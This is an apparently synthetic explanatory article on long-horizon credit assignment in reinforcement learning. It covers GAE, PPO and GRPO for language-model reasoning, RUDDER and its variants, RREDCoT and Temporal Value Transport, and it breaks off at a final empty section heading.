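# Long-horizon credit assignment in deep reinforcement learning: RUDDER, Temporal Value Transport and hindsight methods

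## Why are delayed rewards hard to learn from, and how far does advantage estimation help?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. Occasionally it receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing, and it learns to choose actions that increase its total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. This method has trained programs to play video games, make simulated robots walk and steer stratospheric balloons. Developers now also use it to teach large language models to reason through mathematics and operate software.

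Credit assignment is the task of working out how much each action contributed to a later outcome. Minsky raised it as a problem for learning machines in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), where he wrote, "Each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions" (quoted in Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Psychologists had found the same difficulty in animals two decades earlier and called it the distal reward problem.

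Delay makes credit assignment harder because a reward that arrives after a hundred actions could be due to any of them. RUDDER, Temporal Value Transport and hindsight credit assignment, which date from 2018 and 2019, try to assign credit across such delays. They set out to improve on the standard tool, an estimate built from a learned value function.

### Values, advantages and the policy gradient

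The policy, written π(a|s), is the rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. One run from start to finish is an episode. The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1. When γ = 1, the return is the sum of the rewards.

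The value function V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s] is the expected return from a state under the current policy. The action value Q(s,a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a] is the expected return when the agent first takes action a and follows the policy from then on. Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

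Policy-gradient methods improve the policy by moving the network's parameters in the direction

g = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ,aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

Here ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the action aₜ more likely. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. Some other quantities, such as the episode's total reward, can replace A and still give the right direction on average. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) point out in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the advantage gives almost the lowest variance of these choices. However, the agent doesn't know the true advantages, so it has to estimate them.

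There are two basic ways to do it. A Monte Carlo estimate uses the returns of complete episodes, V(s) ≈ (G⁽¹⁾ + … + G⁽ⁿ⁾)/n, which is right on average but scatters widely. Bootstrapping puts the agent's own prediction in place of the rewards it has not yet seen, V(sₜ) ≈ rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁). This scatters less, but any error in V goes straight into the estimate. The gap between the two sides of the bootstrapped estimate is the temporal-difference (TD) residual:

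δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

A positive residual means that a step turned out better than the value function predicted.

### The key-and-door example

A small task modelled on the Key-to-Door benchmark illustrates the difficulty. An episode lasts 100 steps. At step 1 the agent either picks up a key or leaves it, each with probability 0.5. From step 2 to step 99 it collects apples, whose total reward has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25 regardless of what happened at step 1. At step 100 it reaches a door, which gives a reward of 10 with probability 1 if the agent has the key and with probability 0.1 if it doesn't. The state shows at every step whether the agent has the key, and the discount factor γ is 1.

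| Choice at step 1 | Expected apples | Expected door reward | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key | 50 | 10 | 60 | +4.5 |
| Leave the key | 50 | 1 | 51 | −4.5 |

The value of the first state is the average of 60 and 51, or 55.5. The learner's task is to find the two differences from this average, +4.5 and −4.5.

The difficulty here is credit assignment. Exploration, or finding the reward in the first place, is hardly a problem because half of all episodes contain the key and the reward it earns. Pignatelli and colleagues use a similar task to separate the two problems. They argue that until an agent has opened the door at least a few times, poor exploration may explain its failure, but that if the data includes successful episodes and the agent still does not learn from them, the cause is credit assignment.

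Memory is also a separate problem from credit assignment. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines the credit assignment length of a decision as the smallest number of steps after which the best action has earned strictly more reward, on average, than the alternatives. For the key, this length is 100 steps, the whole episode. Yet the agent doesn't need to remember anything to act, because the door gives the reward without requiring a decision.

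To test the two abilities separately, Ni and colleagues built a pair of T-shaped mazes. In the passive maze, the agent sees at the start which arm holds the goal and must remember it down a long corridor. In the active maze, it must first take one step the wrong way to get that information, and the benefit of that step comes only at the end. Agents with a Transformer, the network design behind language models, solved the passive maze with 1,500 steps to remember. They failed in the active maze at 250 steps, and also struggled at 250 steps in a version of Key-to-Door with apples. The result shows that better memory alone does not remove the learning rule's difficulty with delayed rewards, but the networks were small and trained with standard bootstrapping algorithms, so it does not establish a limit for larger systems. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) makes a related distinction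 for today's language-model agents, between the number of decisions a task needs and the amount of text a model can attend to.

### Variance, discounting and bias

Suppose the agent simply compares average returns with and without the key. The difference it is looking for is 9. With n episodes of each kind, the standard error of that difference is √((25² + 25² + 3²)/n), where the 3 is the standard deviation of the door reward without the key. The difference reaches three standard errors at n ≈ 140, so the agent needs about 280 episodes to settle a single choice between two actions. Nearly all of the noise comes from apples, which have nothing to do with the key. (Temporal Value Transport's designers put this dependence into a signal-to-noise formula.)

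A discount factor below 1 reduces the noise from distant rewards, but it also shrinks their signal. The door lies 99 steps after the key, so the difference of 9 shrinks to 3.3 at γ = 0.99 and to 0.16 at γ = 0.96, while the nearer apples keep most of their weight. If the apple rewards are independent from step to step and equally variable, the 140 episodes per action become roughly 440 at γ = 0.99 and 54,000 at γ = 0.96. Discounting uses closeness in time as a proxy for relevance, an assumption that *Hindsight Credit Assignment* rejects.

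Bootstrapping avoids the apple noise only if the value function already reflects the key, which it does not early in training. A network that predicts the same value for step 2 with and without the key gives the same residual for both choices, so the policy learns nothing about picking it up. The prediction for step 100 has to become accurate first, then the one for step 99, and so on back to the beginning. Ni and colleagues interpret their credit assignment length as the number of one-step updates needed to carry information about the reward back to the decision. "RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" contains theorems on how this correction slows as the delay grows.

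### Generalized advantage estimation

Between one step of real reward and a whole episode of it lies a range of compromises. An estimate can use k steps of real rewards and then bootstrap:

Âₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ)

This equals δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹δₜ₊ₖ₋₁, because every intermediate value appears in that sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels. Increasing k reduces reliance on V but adds noise.

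Schulman and colleagues took no single k. Their generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, averages all of these estimates with weights (1 − λ), (1 − λ)λ, (1 − λ)λ² and so on, where λ is a second number from 0 to 1. The residual l steps ahead appears in every estimate with k greater than l, and the weights of those estimates add up to λˡ. The average therefore reduces to

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + … = Σₗ (γλ)ˡ δₜ₊ₗ

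At λ = 0, only the first residual remains, which is pure bootstrapping. At λ = 1, the sum equals the observed discounted return minus V(sₜ), a Monte Carlo estimate with the value function as a baseline. A baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, so at λ = 1 an error in V adds noise but no bias.

Although γ and λ are multiplied together in the formula, they bias the advantage estimate in different ways. Setting γ below 1 gives later rewards less weight, which introduces bias even when the value function V is perfect, whereas setting λ below 1 introduces bias only to the extent that V is wrong. Consistent with this, Schulman and colleagues found that the best λ was much lower than the best γ.

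In the key-and-door example, an exact value function solves the problem. Taking the key moves the agent from a state worth 55.5 to one worth 60, so the first residual is +4.5; leaving the key gives −4.5. At γ = 1 and λ = 0, one episode per action is enough to tell the two actions apart. At λ = 0.95 the apples add some noise back, but about 13 episodes per action would be enough, again assuming independent apples. With an untrained value function and the common settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, however, the door reward reaches step 1 with a weight of (0.99 × 0.95)⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0023, which shrinks the difference of 9 between the actions to 0.02. How much advantage estimation helps therefore depends on whether V has learned the value of the key, and learning that is the original credit assignment problem.

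Reward shaping, which means adding artificial rewards to guide learning, offers another way to see this. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and replace each reward by

r̃ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Over an episode the added terms cancel in sequence, and the discounted return from state s changes only by −Φ(s), which is the same for every action. The advantages stay as they were, and so, as Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999, does the best policy for the discounted return. If Φ is the value function V, the shaped reward is exactly the TD residual. GAE is then a two-stage procedure: use V to move rewards closer to the actions that earned them, then apply the steeper discount γλ to cut off what still arrives late.

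How well the first stage works depends on the accuracy of V. Schulman and colleagues measure the delay with a response function, the change that an action makes to the expected reward l steps later. For the key, it is zero for 98 steps after the choice and ±4.5 at the 99th. Shaping with the exact value function at γ = 1 moves the whole ±4.5 to the moment of choice, where it is not discounted. If the value function is uninformative, the ±4.5 stays at the door, far beyond the horizon of roughly 17 steps set by γλ = 0.94.

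In 2015 the method gave strong results on simulated robots. A two-legged figure with 10 actuators learned a stable running gait from the equivalent of 5.8 days of experience, a four-legged one learned to walk, and the two-legged one also learned to get up off the ground. The best λ was generally between 0.9 and 0.99. Controlling these robots was hard, but the tasks were an easy test of learning from delayed rewards. They gave a reward every hundredth of a second, mostly for forward speed or head height, so a few dozen steps covered much of the effect of a joint movement.

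### The same limit in language models

GAE became part of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that developers later carried over from games and robots to language models. PPO collects a batch of episodes, estimates the advantages and updates the policy several times on the same batch. To keep the steps small it maximises the average of

min( ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âₜ )

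where ρₜ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one and ε is often 0.2. Once a probability has moved that far in the favoured direction, the incentive to move it further disappears.

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In math problems, the only reward usually comes at the end, when a checker compares the final answer with the correct one. Developers usually set γ to 1, which removes one source of decay, but the customary λ of 0.95 still reduces the final reward's weight to 0.006 over 100 tokens and to about 5 × 10⁻²³ over 1,000.

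In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (March 2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, on competition mathematics, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Under standard PPO, the model's answers soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. Its final score on the AIME, a competition for American high-school students, was 5.6 per cent.

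They traced the collapse to two faults in the value function. The first was that developers commonly copy the initial value network from a reward model, which has learned to score finished answers. It tends to score an unfinished answer low simply because it is unfinished, so its predictions rise as the text grows. Each token then has a small positive residual, and GAE adds these up, inflating the advantages of the earliest tokens most. Training on those advantages favoured early tokens and shortened the answers. The second fault was that the value network's own training targets were computed with λ = 0.95, and this decay left the outcome with little effect on its predictions for early tokens.

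The repaired version, VC-PPO, changes both. Before the policy starts to learn, the value network trains on complete returns from a frozen policy until its predictions fit them. Once policy training begins, the value network keeps learning with λ = 1, while the policy's advantages use a smaller λ. With answers of up to about 8,000 tokens, the AIME score rose from 5.6 to 41.9. Also setting the policy's λ to 1 lowered the score to 29.4, which suggests that the policy benefits from lower variance even when the value network does not require it.

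An arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient when it is used only as a baseline. When λ is below 1, the advantage estimate also bootstraps from the value function, and the 2015 analysis shows that this can add bias. The gain from pretraining also suggests that it does. Yuan and colleagues' argument that an arbitrary value function adds no bias therefore applies only to the baseline.

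A follow-up in April 2025, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, addressed the fixed λ. Answers range from very short to extremely long, and no single λ suits them all. VAPO makes the sum of the weights, 1/(1 − λ), proportional to the answer's length l, which gives

λ = 1 − 1/(αl), with α = 0.05

An answer of 1,000 tokens gets λ = 0.98, and one of 10,000 gets 0.998. For answers shorter than 400 tokens, the rule gives a smaller λ than the usual 0.95. The table shows scores on the 2024 AIME for the same base model. DAPO, in the second row, is a refined method that has no value function.

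| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ for value network and policy | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent λ | 45 |

VAPO makes seven changes to PPO, some of which concern exploration or the weighting of long answers, so its ten-point lead over DAPO can't be attributed to better credit assignment alone. The three largest drops in score, however, come from removing the changes to value learning and λ. The new λ gives a window of about 5 per cent of the answer, and the final reward's direct weight at the first token is still only about 2 × 10⁻⁹, whatever the answer's length. Beyond that window, the value network has to supply the credit, as it does for the key when V is exact.

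Others gave up the value function altogether. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for two reasons: a value network is typically about as large as the policy and doubles as a burden on memory and computation, and a reward on the last token alone makes accurate values for every token hard to learn. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 in the original experiments, and computes for answer i

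Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Every token of the answer receives this same number, so credit does not decay with distance. GRPO has no value function that could be wrong, but it also does not distinguish decisive steps from idle ones. In the key-and-door task, it would give the choice of the key and every move among the apples identical credit, and the agent would again need about 140 episodes per action. Mathematics problems are easier because the only reward is a bounded one at the end, with nothing like the apples along the way. In the ByteDance comparison with 8,000-token answers, GRPO scored 35.8, far above standard PPO but below the repaired version. With 16,000-token answers, repaired PPO led GRPO by 48.8 to 38.9 on AIME, although GRPO was marginally ahead on a test of general science questions.

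Dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantage of a rare right answer, a side effect that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts among GRPO's biases. When half of 64 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of +1. When only one is right, it gets +7.9, and so does every token in it, including those in any mistaken steps.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) calls uniform credit a crude approximation that works for shorter runs. Hard competition problems already take 10,000 to 30,000 tokens, and in one setup where agents repair real software, runs averaged about 64 rounds of action and response and 131,000 tokens. If such a run fails because of one bad command in the third round, GRPO penalises the dozens of sound actions that follow as heavily as the bad command.

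## How does RUDDER turn one final reward into rewards for single steps?

GRPO gives every step of an episode the same credit, whereas RUDDER, short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards", rewards each step for the change it makes to the expected outcome. The action value Q is the expected immediate reward plus the expected sum of all later rewards. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) argue that the later rewards make Q hard to learn. If their expected sum were always zero, the agent could learn Q by averaging immediate rewards.

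### How delay harms the standard estimates

In analysing bootstrapping, the RUDDER paper assumes that all estimates of Q start at zero, that the only reward comes at the end, and that each update moves an estimate a fraction α of the way towards its target. An action i steps before the end then gets its first update no earlier than episode i, and that update is αⁱ⁺¹ times the reward. The key lies 99 steps before the door, so with α = 0.3 the factor is about 5 × 10⁻⁵³. The paper concludes that the number of updates needed to correct the bias grows exponentially with the delay.

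However, the theorem covers only the first update. If every episode follows the same sequence of states, later updates add up, and the estimate for the key gets halfway to its final value after roughly 330 episodes. This number grows in proportion to the delay, not exponentially, so the exponential claim must depend on tasks in which chance or exploration sends the agent along a different path each time.

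With Monte Carlo estimation, one unpredictable reward raises the variance of the estimate for every earlier state and action that can lead to it. If each state has c predecessors on average, a reward k steps away affects more than cᵏ estimates. The number of affected estimates grows exponentially until the reward affects every reachable state, then linearly.

### Moving the reward without changing the task

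RUDDER collects all the rewards of an episode into one sum at the end and spreads that sum over the steps. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call two decision processes return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. A redistribution that preserves each episode's total meets this condition, so the best policies stay the same however badly the reward is spread (Theorem 1).

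Theorem 2 identifies the ideal spread. Let Q(sₜ,aₜ) be the expected total for the whole episode, including what the agent has already collected, given the state and action at step t. Expected future reward is zero after every action exactly when the redistributed reward r̂ₜ has the mean

E[r̂ₜ] = Q(sₜ,aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁)

If the expected reward after step t is zero, the rewards given up to and including step t must add up to the expected total, Q(sₜ,aₜ). The same holds at step t − 1, so subtracting the earlier total from the later one gives the reward for step t, Q(sₜ,aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁). The first step has no earlier value to subtract, so its reward is Q(s₁,a₁).

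In an ordinary Markov decision process, the expected reward depends only on the current state and action. RUDDER's redistributed reward also depends on the previous state and action, so arriving in a state from a better position lowers the reward and arriving from a worse one raises it. The new reward is therefore not Markov, and the Bellman equation, which defines Q as the immediate reward plus the expected Q of the next step, no longer holds in general. The choice between actions is unaffected because, in any given state, the previous value shifts the average reward of every action by the same amount, which leaves the advantages unchanged.

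In the key-and-door example, the ideal redistribution looks like this:

| Step | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 51 |
| 2 to 99 | apples collected minus apples expected | apples collected minus apples expected |
| 100 | 0 | −1 (probability 0.9) or +9 (probability 0.1) |

After step 1, every reward is zero on average. The two rewards at step 1 differ by exactly 9, so one episode per action is enough.

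Each episode's total reward is unchanged, though, so a learner that adds up all the rewards from step 1 onwards faces the same apple noise as before. Ignoring the later rewards reduces this noise, but is safe only if their mean is zero. When the redistribution is imperfect, Theorem 1's guarantee still covers a learner that uses the full return, but not one that uses only the immediate reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues suggest estimating the leftover expected reward, κ, and correcting for it. However, they learn κ by temporal differences, which brings back the bootstrapping that RUDDER was meant to avoid.

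### Learning the redistribution

The agent does not know the Q-values, so RUDDER estimates their differences with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads a sequence one step at a time and stores information in memory cells. After each step the LSTM predicts the total reward of the whole episode, ĝₜ. The redistributed reward is the change in this prediction:

r̂ₜ = ĝₜ − ĝₜ₋₁

At the end, RUDDER adds a correction equal to the true total minus the last prediction, so that the rewards sum to that total. In the example, this correction is the −1 or +9 at the door.

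A network can predict the return well and still put the reward in the wrong place. The state at step 100 shows whether the agent has the key, so the network can read this from the last state without remembering step 1. Its prediction then changes at the door, and taking the key gets no reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem "explaining away". They solve it by feeding the network the differences between consecutive states. The key then appears in the input only when the agent takes it, so the LSTM has to store that event, and its prediction changes at that step.

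Rewarding episodes may be rare early in training, so RUDDER keeps stretches of play in a "lessons buffer" (up to 128 in the Atari experiments) and trains the LSTM on them repeatedly. It favours stretches whose return the LSTM predicted badly or whose return was far from the average.

### Three small tasks

The first experiments used tasks with adjustable delays that were small enough to store Q in a table. In the grid world, the agent can walk to a bomb and try to defuse it, which gives a large reward at the end with probability 0.5, or run away and collect small rewards immediately. RUDDER learned faster than Monte Carlo estimation, Q-learning and Monte Carlo tree search at every delay. According to the appendix, however, these runs used the optimal redistribution, so they show the benefit of an ideal redistribution, not how well a network can learn one.

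In the choice task, only the first action matters. Random visits to "charged" states then raise or lower the total reward, which the agent receives at the end. These changes cancel on average, as the apple rewards do when comparing episodes with and without the key. In the trace-back task, moving up and then right gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other opening gives 50 immediately. The table gives the mean number of episodes needed to solve each task. Q-learning here uses eligibility traces, which pass each update back to earlier steps with decaying weight.

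| Task and delay | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning | Best shaping method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, 10 steps | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 | not tested |
| Choice, 35 steps | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 | not tested |
| Trace-back, 6 steps | 727 to 996 | not tested | 14,720 | 4,036 |
| Trace-back, 20 steps | 1,049 to 1,159 | not tested | 186,874 | 35,852 |

RUDDER's learning time barely changes with the delay, which is the strongest evidence for the method. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe its advantage as exponential, but these results don't show an exponential advantage. Q-learning's time grows roughly with the square of the delay in the trace-back task. In the choice task it grows more slowly than that, and Monte Carlo's time grows only a little faster than the delay. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also left Monte Carlo out of the trace-back task, noting that it would solve the task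 very fast.

### Atari games

The larger test covered 52 Atari games, with three random seeds per game and 200 million frames of play. The baseline was a version of PPO that uses RUDDER's exploration method and scales rewards instead of keeping only their sign, so that a large delayed reward stays large. Both agents used settings tuned for the baseline.

RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and the baseline in 23, a split that coin tosses could easily produce. The case for the method rests more on four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected for their delayed rewards:

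| Game | PPO, final score | PPO with RUDDER, final score |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |

In Bowling, the game gives a reward only after a turn of more than 200 frames, and RUDDER moved that reward to the actions that steered the ball. In Seaquest, it rewarded surfacing for oxygen. Skiing, which penalizes missed gates only at the end of a run, is not one of the four games, and both agents got practically the same poor score in it.

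In other games, RUDDER lowered the final score, by 77 per cent in Gopher and by 53 per cent in Hero. Arjona-Medina and colleagues found spurious redistributed rewards in Hero and explaining away in Double Dunk. Using the difference between frames as input only partly addressed explaining away, because the Atari input also included the current frame.

The LSTM processed games in chunks of about 500 frames to save computing time. If a game was still running at the end of a chunk, PPO's value function estimated the remaining reward. Credit assignment across delays longer than a chunk therefore still depended on bootstrapping.

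### Is RUDDER more than a good value function?

The ideal redistributed reward is built from the Q-values that the agent has to learn. Reward shaping with an exact value function would have the same effect, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that it also makes expected future reward zero.

The RUDDER paper objects that shaping keeps the original reward, which still arrives late and still has to be propagated back to earlier steps. This is true for most potentials, but if the potential is the exact value function, its drop from 10 to 0 at the door cancels the reward of 10 given there. The paper also objects that ordinary shaping depends on states and not on actions, but in this example the next state reveals the action, because it includes whether the agent has the key.

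The RUDDER paper's better argument is about how the network learns. A value network at step 2 has to predict the return before it has seen any apples, so the noise from the apples hides the effect of the key. By the last step, the LSTM has seen every apple. Once it has learned to add them up, the only remaining noise comes from the door and has a standard deviation of at most 3, so a handful of episodes can be enough to learn the key's value. RUDDER's training therefore gives the last prediction the most weight. To get that prediction right, the LSTM must store the key at step 1, and storing it changes the prediction at that step even while the early predictions are still inaccurate. Errors shared by two consecutive predictions cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

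Arjona-Medina and colleagues report that they first tried using an LSTM as a value function, and that this failed. They say that in the choice task, RUDDER had found the solution while the LSTM's error was still too large for it to serve as a value function. This claim most clearly distinguishes RUDDER from a value function, but it has the least evidence because they did not publish those results.

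The same argument implies that the method should fail when the noise comes from events the network cannot observe, because seeing the whole episode then helps much less. Q also depends on the policy, so the redistribution goes out of date as the agent improves. Arjona-Medina and colleagues add that training the LSTM takes extra time, which may not be worthwhile when rewards are prompt, that LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences, and that unwarranted changes in the prediction give the agent spurious rewards.

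### From sequence models to simple sums

A simpler approach drops the sequence model. Least-squares return decomposition learns a reward r̂(s,a) for each state and action by minimising

E[ (G − Σₜ r̂(sₜ,aₜ))² ]

where G is the return of the whole episode. Summing over every step is expensive in long episodes, so a variant called randomized return decomposition fits the return with a random subsequence of steps, scaled up to the full length. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, describe this as a compromise between the complexity of the decomposition and the accuracy of the estimate.

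These least-squares methods solve a somewhat different problem from RUDDER's. In the key-and-door task, a function that assigns the apple rewards to the steps where the agent eats apples, and the door reward to the step where it opens the door, already fits the return as well as any function can, so nothing in the loss moves the door's reward back to the key. Least squares is useful when each step earns its own reward but the environment reveals the rewards only at the end, as a total. The usual benchmarks have this form, because experimenters take a simulated robot task that normally gives a reward at every step and give the agent only the total.

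Lin and colleagues argue that RUDDER focuses on predicting the return rather than on how to divide it, while step-by-step least squares doesn't account for the order of events. Their method, Diaster, cuts each episode at a random point and trains a recurrent network to give the two pieces rewards that add up to the return. A step's reward is then how much it raises the reward of the episode so far, averaged over the histories that lead to the same state. Diaster beat the earlier decomposition methods on the robot and maze benchmarks.

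Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues introduced Align-RUDDER in 2020 for tasks where successful episodes are scarce. It starts from demonstrations. Because an LSTM learns poorly from a few examples, Align-RUDDER replaces the LSTM with sequence alignment, which biologists use to find the parts that related proteins share. As few as two demonstrations are enough to build the model. An agent earns reward as its episode matches more of the sequence of events that the demonstrations share. In the video game Minecraft, where getting a diamond requires a long series of tools and materials, the agent occasionally mined one.

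### RUDDER for language models

When the only outcome is success or failure, RUDDER's ideal reward for a step is how much that step changes the probability of success. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2026) applies this to language models that reason at length before they answer. It needs no LSTM because the language model makes the predictions itself.

It first splits a finished piece of reasoning at line breaks and similar marks, then merges the neighbouring segments in which the model had the least uncertainty about the next token. After each segment t it computes two numbers: pₜ, the probability that the model would give the correct reference answer if it stopped there, and vₜ, the probability it assigns to a reference solution. The weight of the next segment is proportional to

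(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ) + (vₜ₊₁ − vₜ)

These weights replace the equal shares that GRPO gives to all tokens. To compute them, the model has to process existing text but not generate any. The derivation reduces the ideal reward to the value of the state after a segment minus the value of the state before it, which is a TD residual. In this setting, redistributing the reward is the same as using a value function, and the new contribution is a way to estimate the value with little compute.

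The estimate counts only the reference solutions, so it undervalues any state from which the model could reach the answer another way. Ielanskyi and colleagues expect this bias to matter little when a problem has essentially one solution, but they concede that the differences could become meaningless when several unrelated solutions are likely.

The RREDCoT paper compared its weights with values estimated by sampling 20 completions from up to 40 points in each piece of reasoning. Sampling took about 80 GPU-hours and RREDCoT about 0.3. The weights and the sampled values agreed fairly well, particularly late in the reasoning. Methods that measure only how strongly a segment influenced the later text, with no information about the right answer, mostly agreed with one another.

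They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for 500 steps on mathematics problems, with answers of up to 25,000 tokens. The scores are percentages:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2 | 42.9 | 26.7 | 90.6 | 78.1 |
| GRPO | 85.0 | 60.0 | 44.2 | 91.5 | 80.4 |
| RREDCoT | 90.8 | 58.3 | 47.5 | 93.5 | 82.3 |

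RREDCoT leads on four of the five tests, but by small margins. An AIME year has 30 problems, so the largest lead is less than two problems. RREDCoT also used 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as GRPO, and Ielanskyi and colleagues do not report how GRPO would have done with the same amount of computation.

The guarantee from Theorem 1 is also weaker here than suggested. It requires the weights to sum to 1, but this run scaled their absolute values to sum to 1. If any segment has a negative weight, the weights themselves sum to less than 1.

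In a smaller experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters used its own answers in place of reference solutions. It beat a comparable GRPO model on three of five tests and lost on two. Using the model's own answers only works on problems that it already solves some of the time.

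## How does Temporal Value Transport use memory to credit distant actions?

Temporal Value Transport (TVT) uses a memory of earlier steps, which the agent may already have, whereas RUDDER trains a separate network to find the steps that changed an episode's expected return. If an agent at the door recalls picking up the key, that recall links the two moments, and the learning algorithm can credit the earlier one directly, skipping the steps in between. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind introduced the method in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, and published the journal version under the same title in *Nature Communications* (2019).

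### Three phases and a noisy middle

The tasks take place in a simulated 3D world and have three phases. In phase 1, which usually lasts five seconds, the agent cannot earn any reward. In phase 2, it spends 30 seconds collecting apples. In phase 3, it can earn a reward that depends on what it did in phase 1. Some tasks require the agent to find information in phase 1, such as a colour it must match later. Others require it to change the world, for example by picking up a key.

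The agent takes 15 steps per second, so phase 2 lasts 450 steps. An apple worth 5 points appears at each of 120 places with probability 0.3. Collecting them all yields 180 points on average, with a variance of 630, whereas phase 3 typically gives at most 10 points.

Hung and colleagues measure the damage with a signal-to-noise ratio. Let Δθ be the change that one episode makes to the policy's parameters through the actions of phase 1. With no discounting,

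SNR ≈ ‖E[Δθ]‖² / ( Var[phase 2 reward] × C(θ) + Var[Δθ without phase 2] )

where C(θ) depends on the policy but not on the rewards. The numerator is the squared length of the average update. The apples do not affect it, because the actions of phase 1 have no influence on how many apples the agent collects. In any single episode, however, the update is multiplied by the whole return, apples included. A lucky harvest therefore reinforces whatever the agent happened to do in phase 1. Once the apple variance dominates the denominator, doubling it halves the ratio.

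In the key-and-door example, the ratio for a policy with a single parameter is 4.5 without the apples and 0.032 with them. Averaging over n episodes multiplies the ratio by n, so with the apples it again takes about 280 episodes to reach a ratio of 9, which corresponds to three standard errors.

### From recall to reward

TVT needs an agent that can recall specific moments, so Hung and colleagues built the Reconstructive Memory Agent. At every step, the agent compresses its observations into a vector and stores it in a new row of its memory. To read the memory, it produces a search key and compares the key with the stored rows. The rows that match best receive attention weights that add up to 1. The agent also produces a read strength, β, which controls how sharply the attention focuses on the best matches.

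The agent learns to recall whatever helps it predict value and choose actions. It also has to reconstruct each image from a compressed vector, so the vector keeps details that have no use yet. In one test, the agent saw a coloured square at the start, without having to look for it, and had to choose the matching square more than 30 seconds later. It learned to attend to those opening steps when making the choice. The test requires memory but no long-term credit assignment, and the agent passed it even with γ = 0.96.

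TVT then edits the rewards of each finished episode before the ordinary policy update:

1. It looks for periods when the read strength exceeds a threshold and takes the strongest read in each. This read, at step t′, is a "splice event".
2. It ignores reads that focus mainly on the recent past, meaning the last 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 25 steps at γ = 0.96. Ordinary learning already covers that range.
3. To every earlier step t outside that range it adds a fictitious reward,

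rₜ → rₜ + α w[t] V(sₜ′₊₁)

Here w[t] is the read's attention to step t, and α, set to 0.9, reduces the value slightly each time it is transported. The value comes from step t′ + 1 because the prediction at that step is the first to use what the agent has just recalled.

For TVT to work on the key-and-door example, the state must be changed so that it no longer shows whether the agent has the key. Otherwise the value network could get this from the current state, and the agent would have no reason to recall step 1. Suppose the agent reaches the door, recalls step 1 with attention 0.8, and correctly predicts a value of 10 with the key and 1 without it. Step 1 then gains 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2 if the agent took the key and 0.72 if it didn't. This ranks the two actions correctly, but the difference is 6.48 when it should be 9.

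The smaller difference is much easier to detect because TVT can use a low discount factor that suppresses the apples' rewards without suppressing the credit for the key. At γ = 0.96, adding the transported value reduces the episodes needed per action from about 54,000 to about 31. Undiscounted returns need 140. The 31 episodes don't include those the agent needs to learn the recall and the value of the door.

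### What the experiments found

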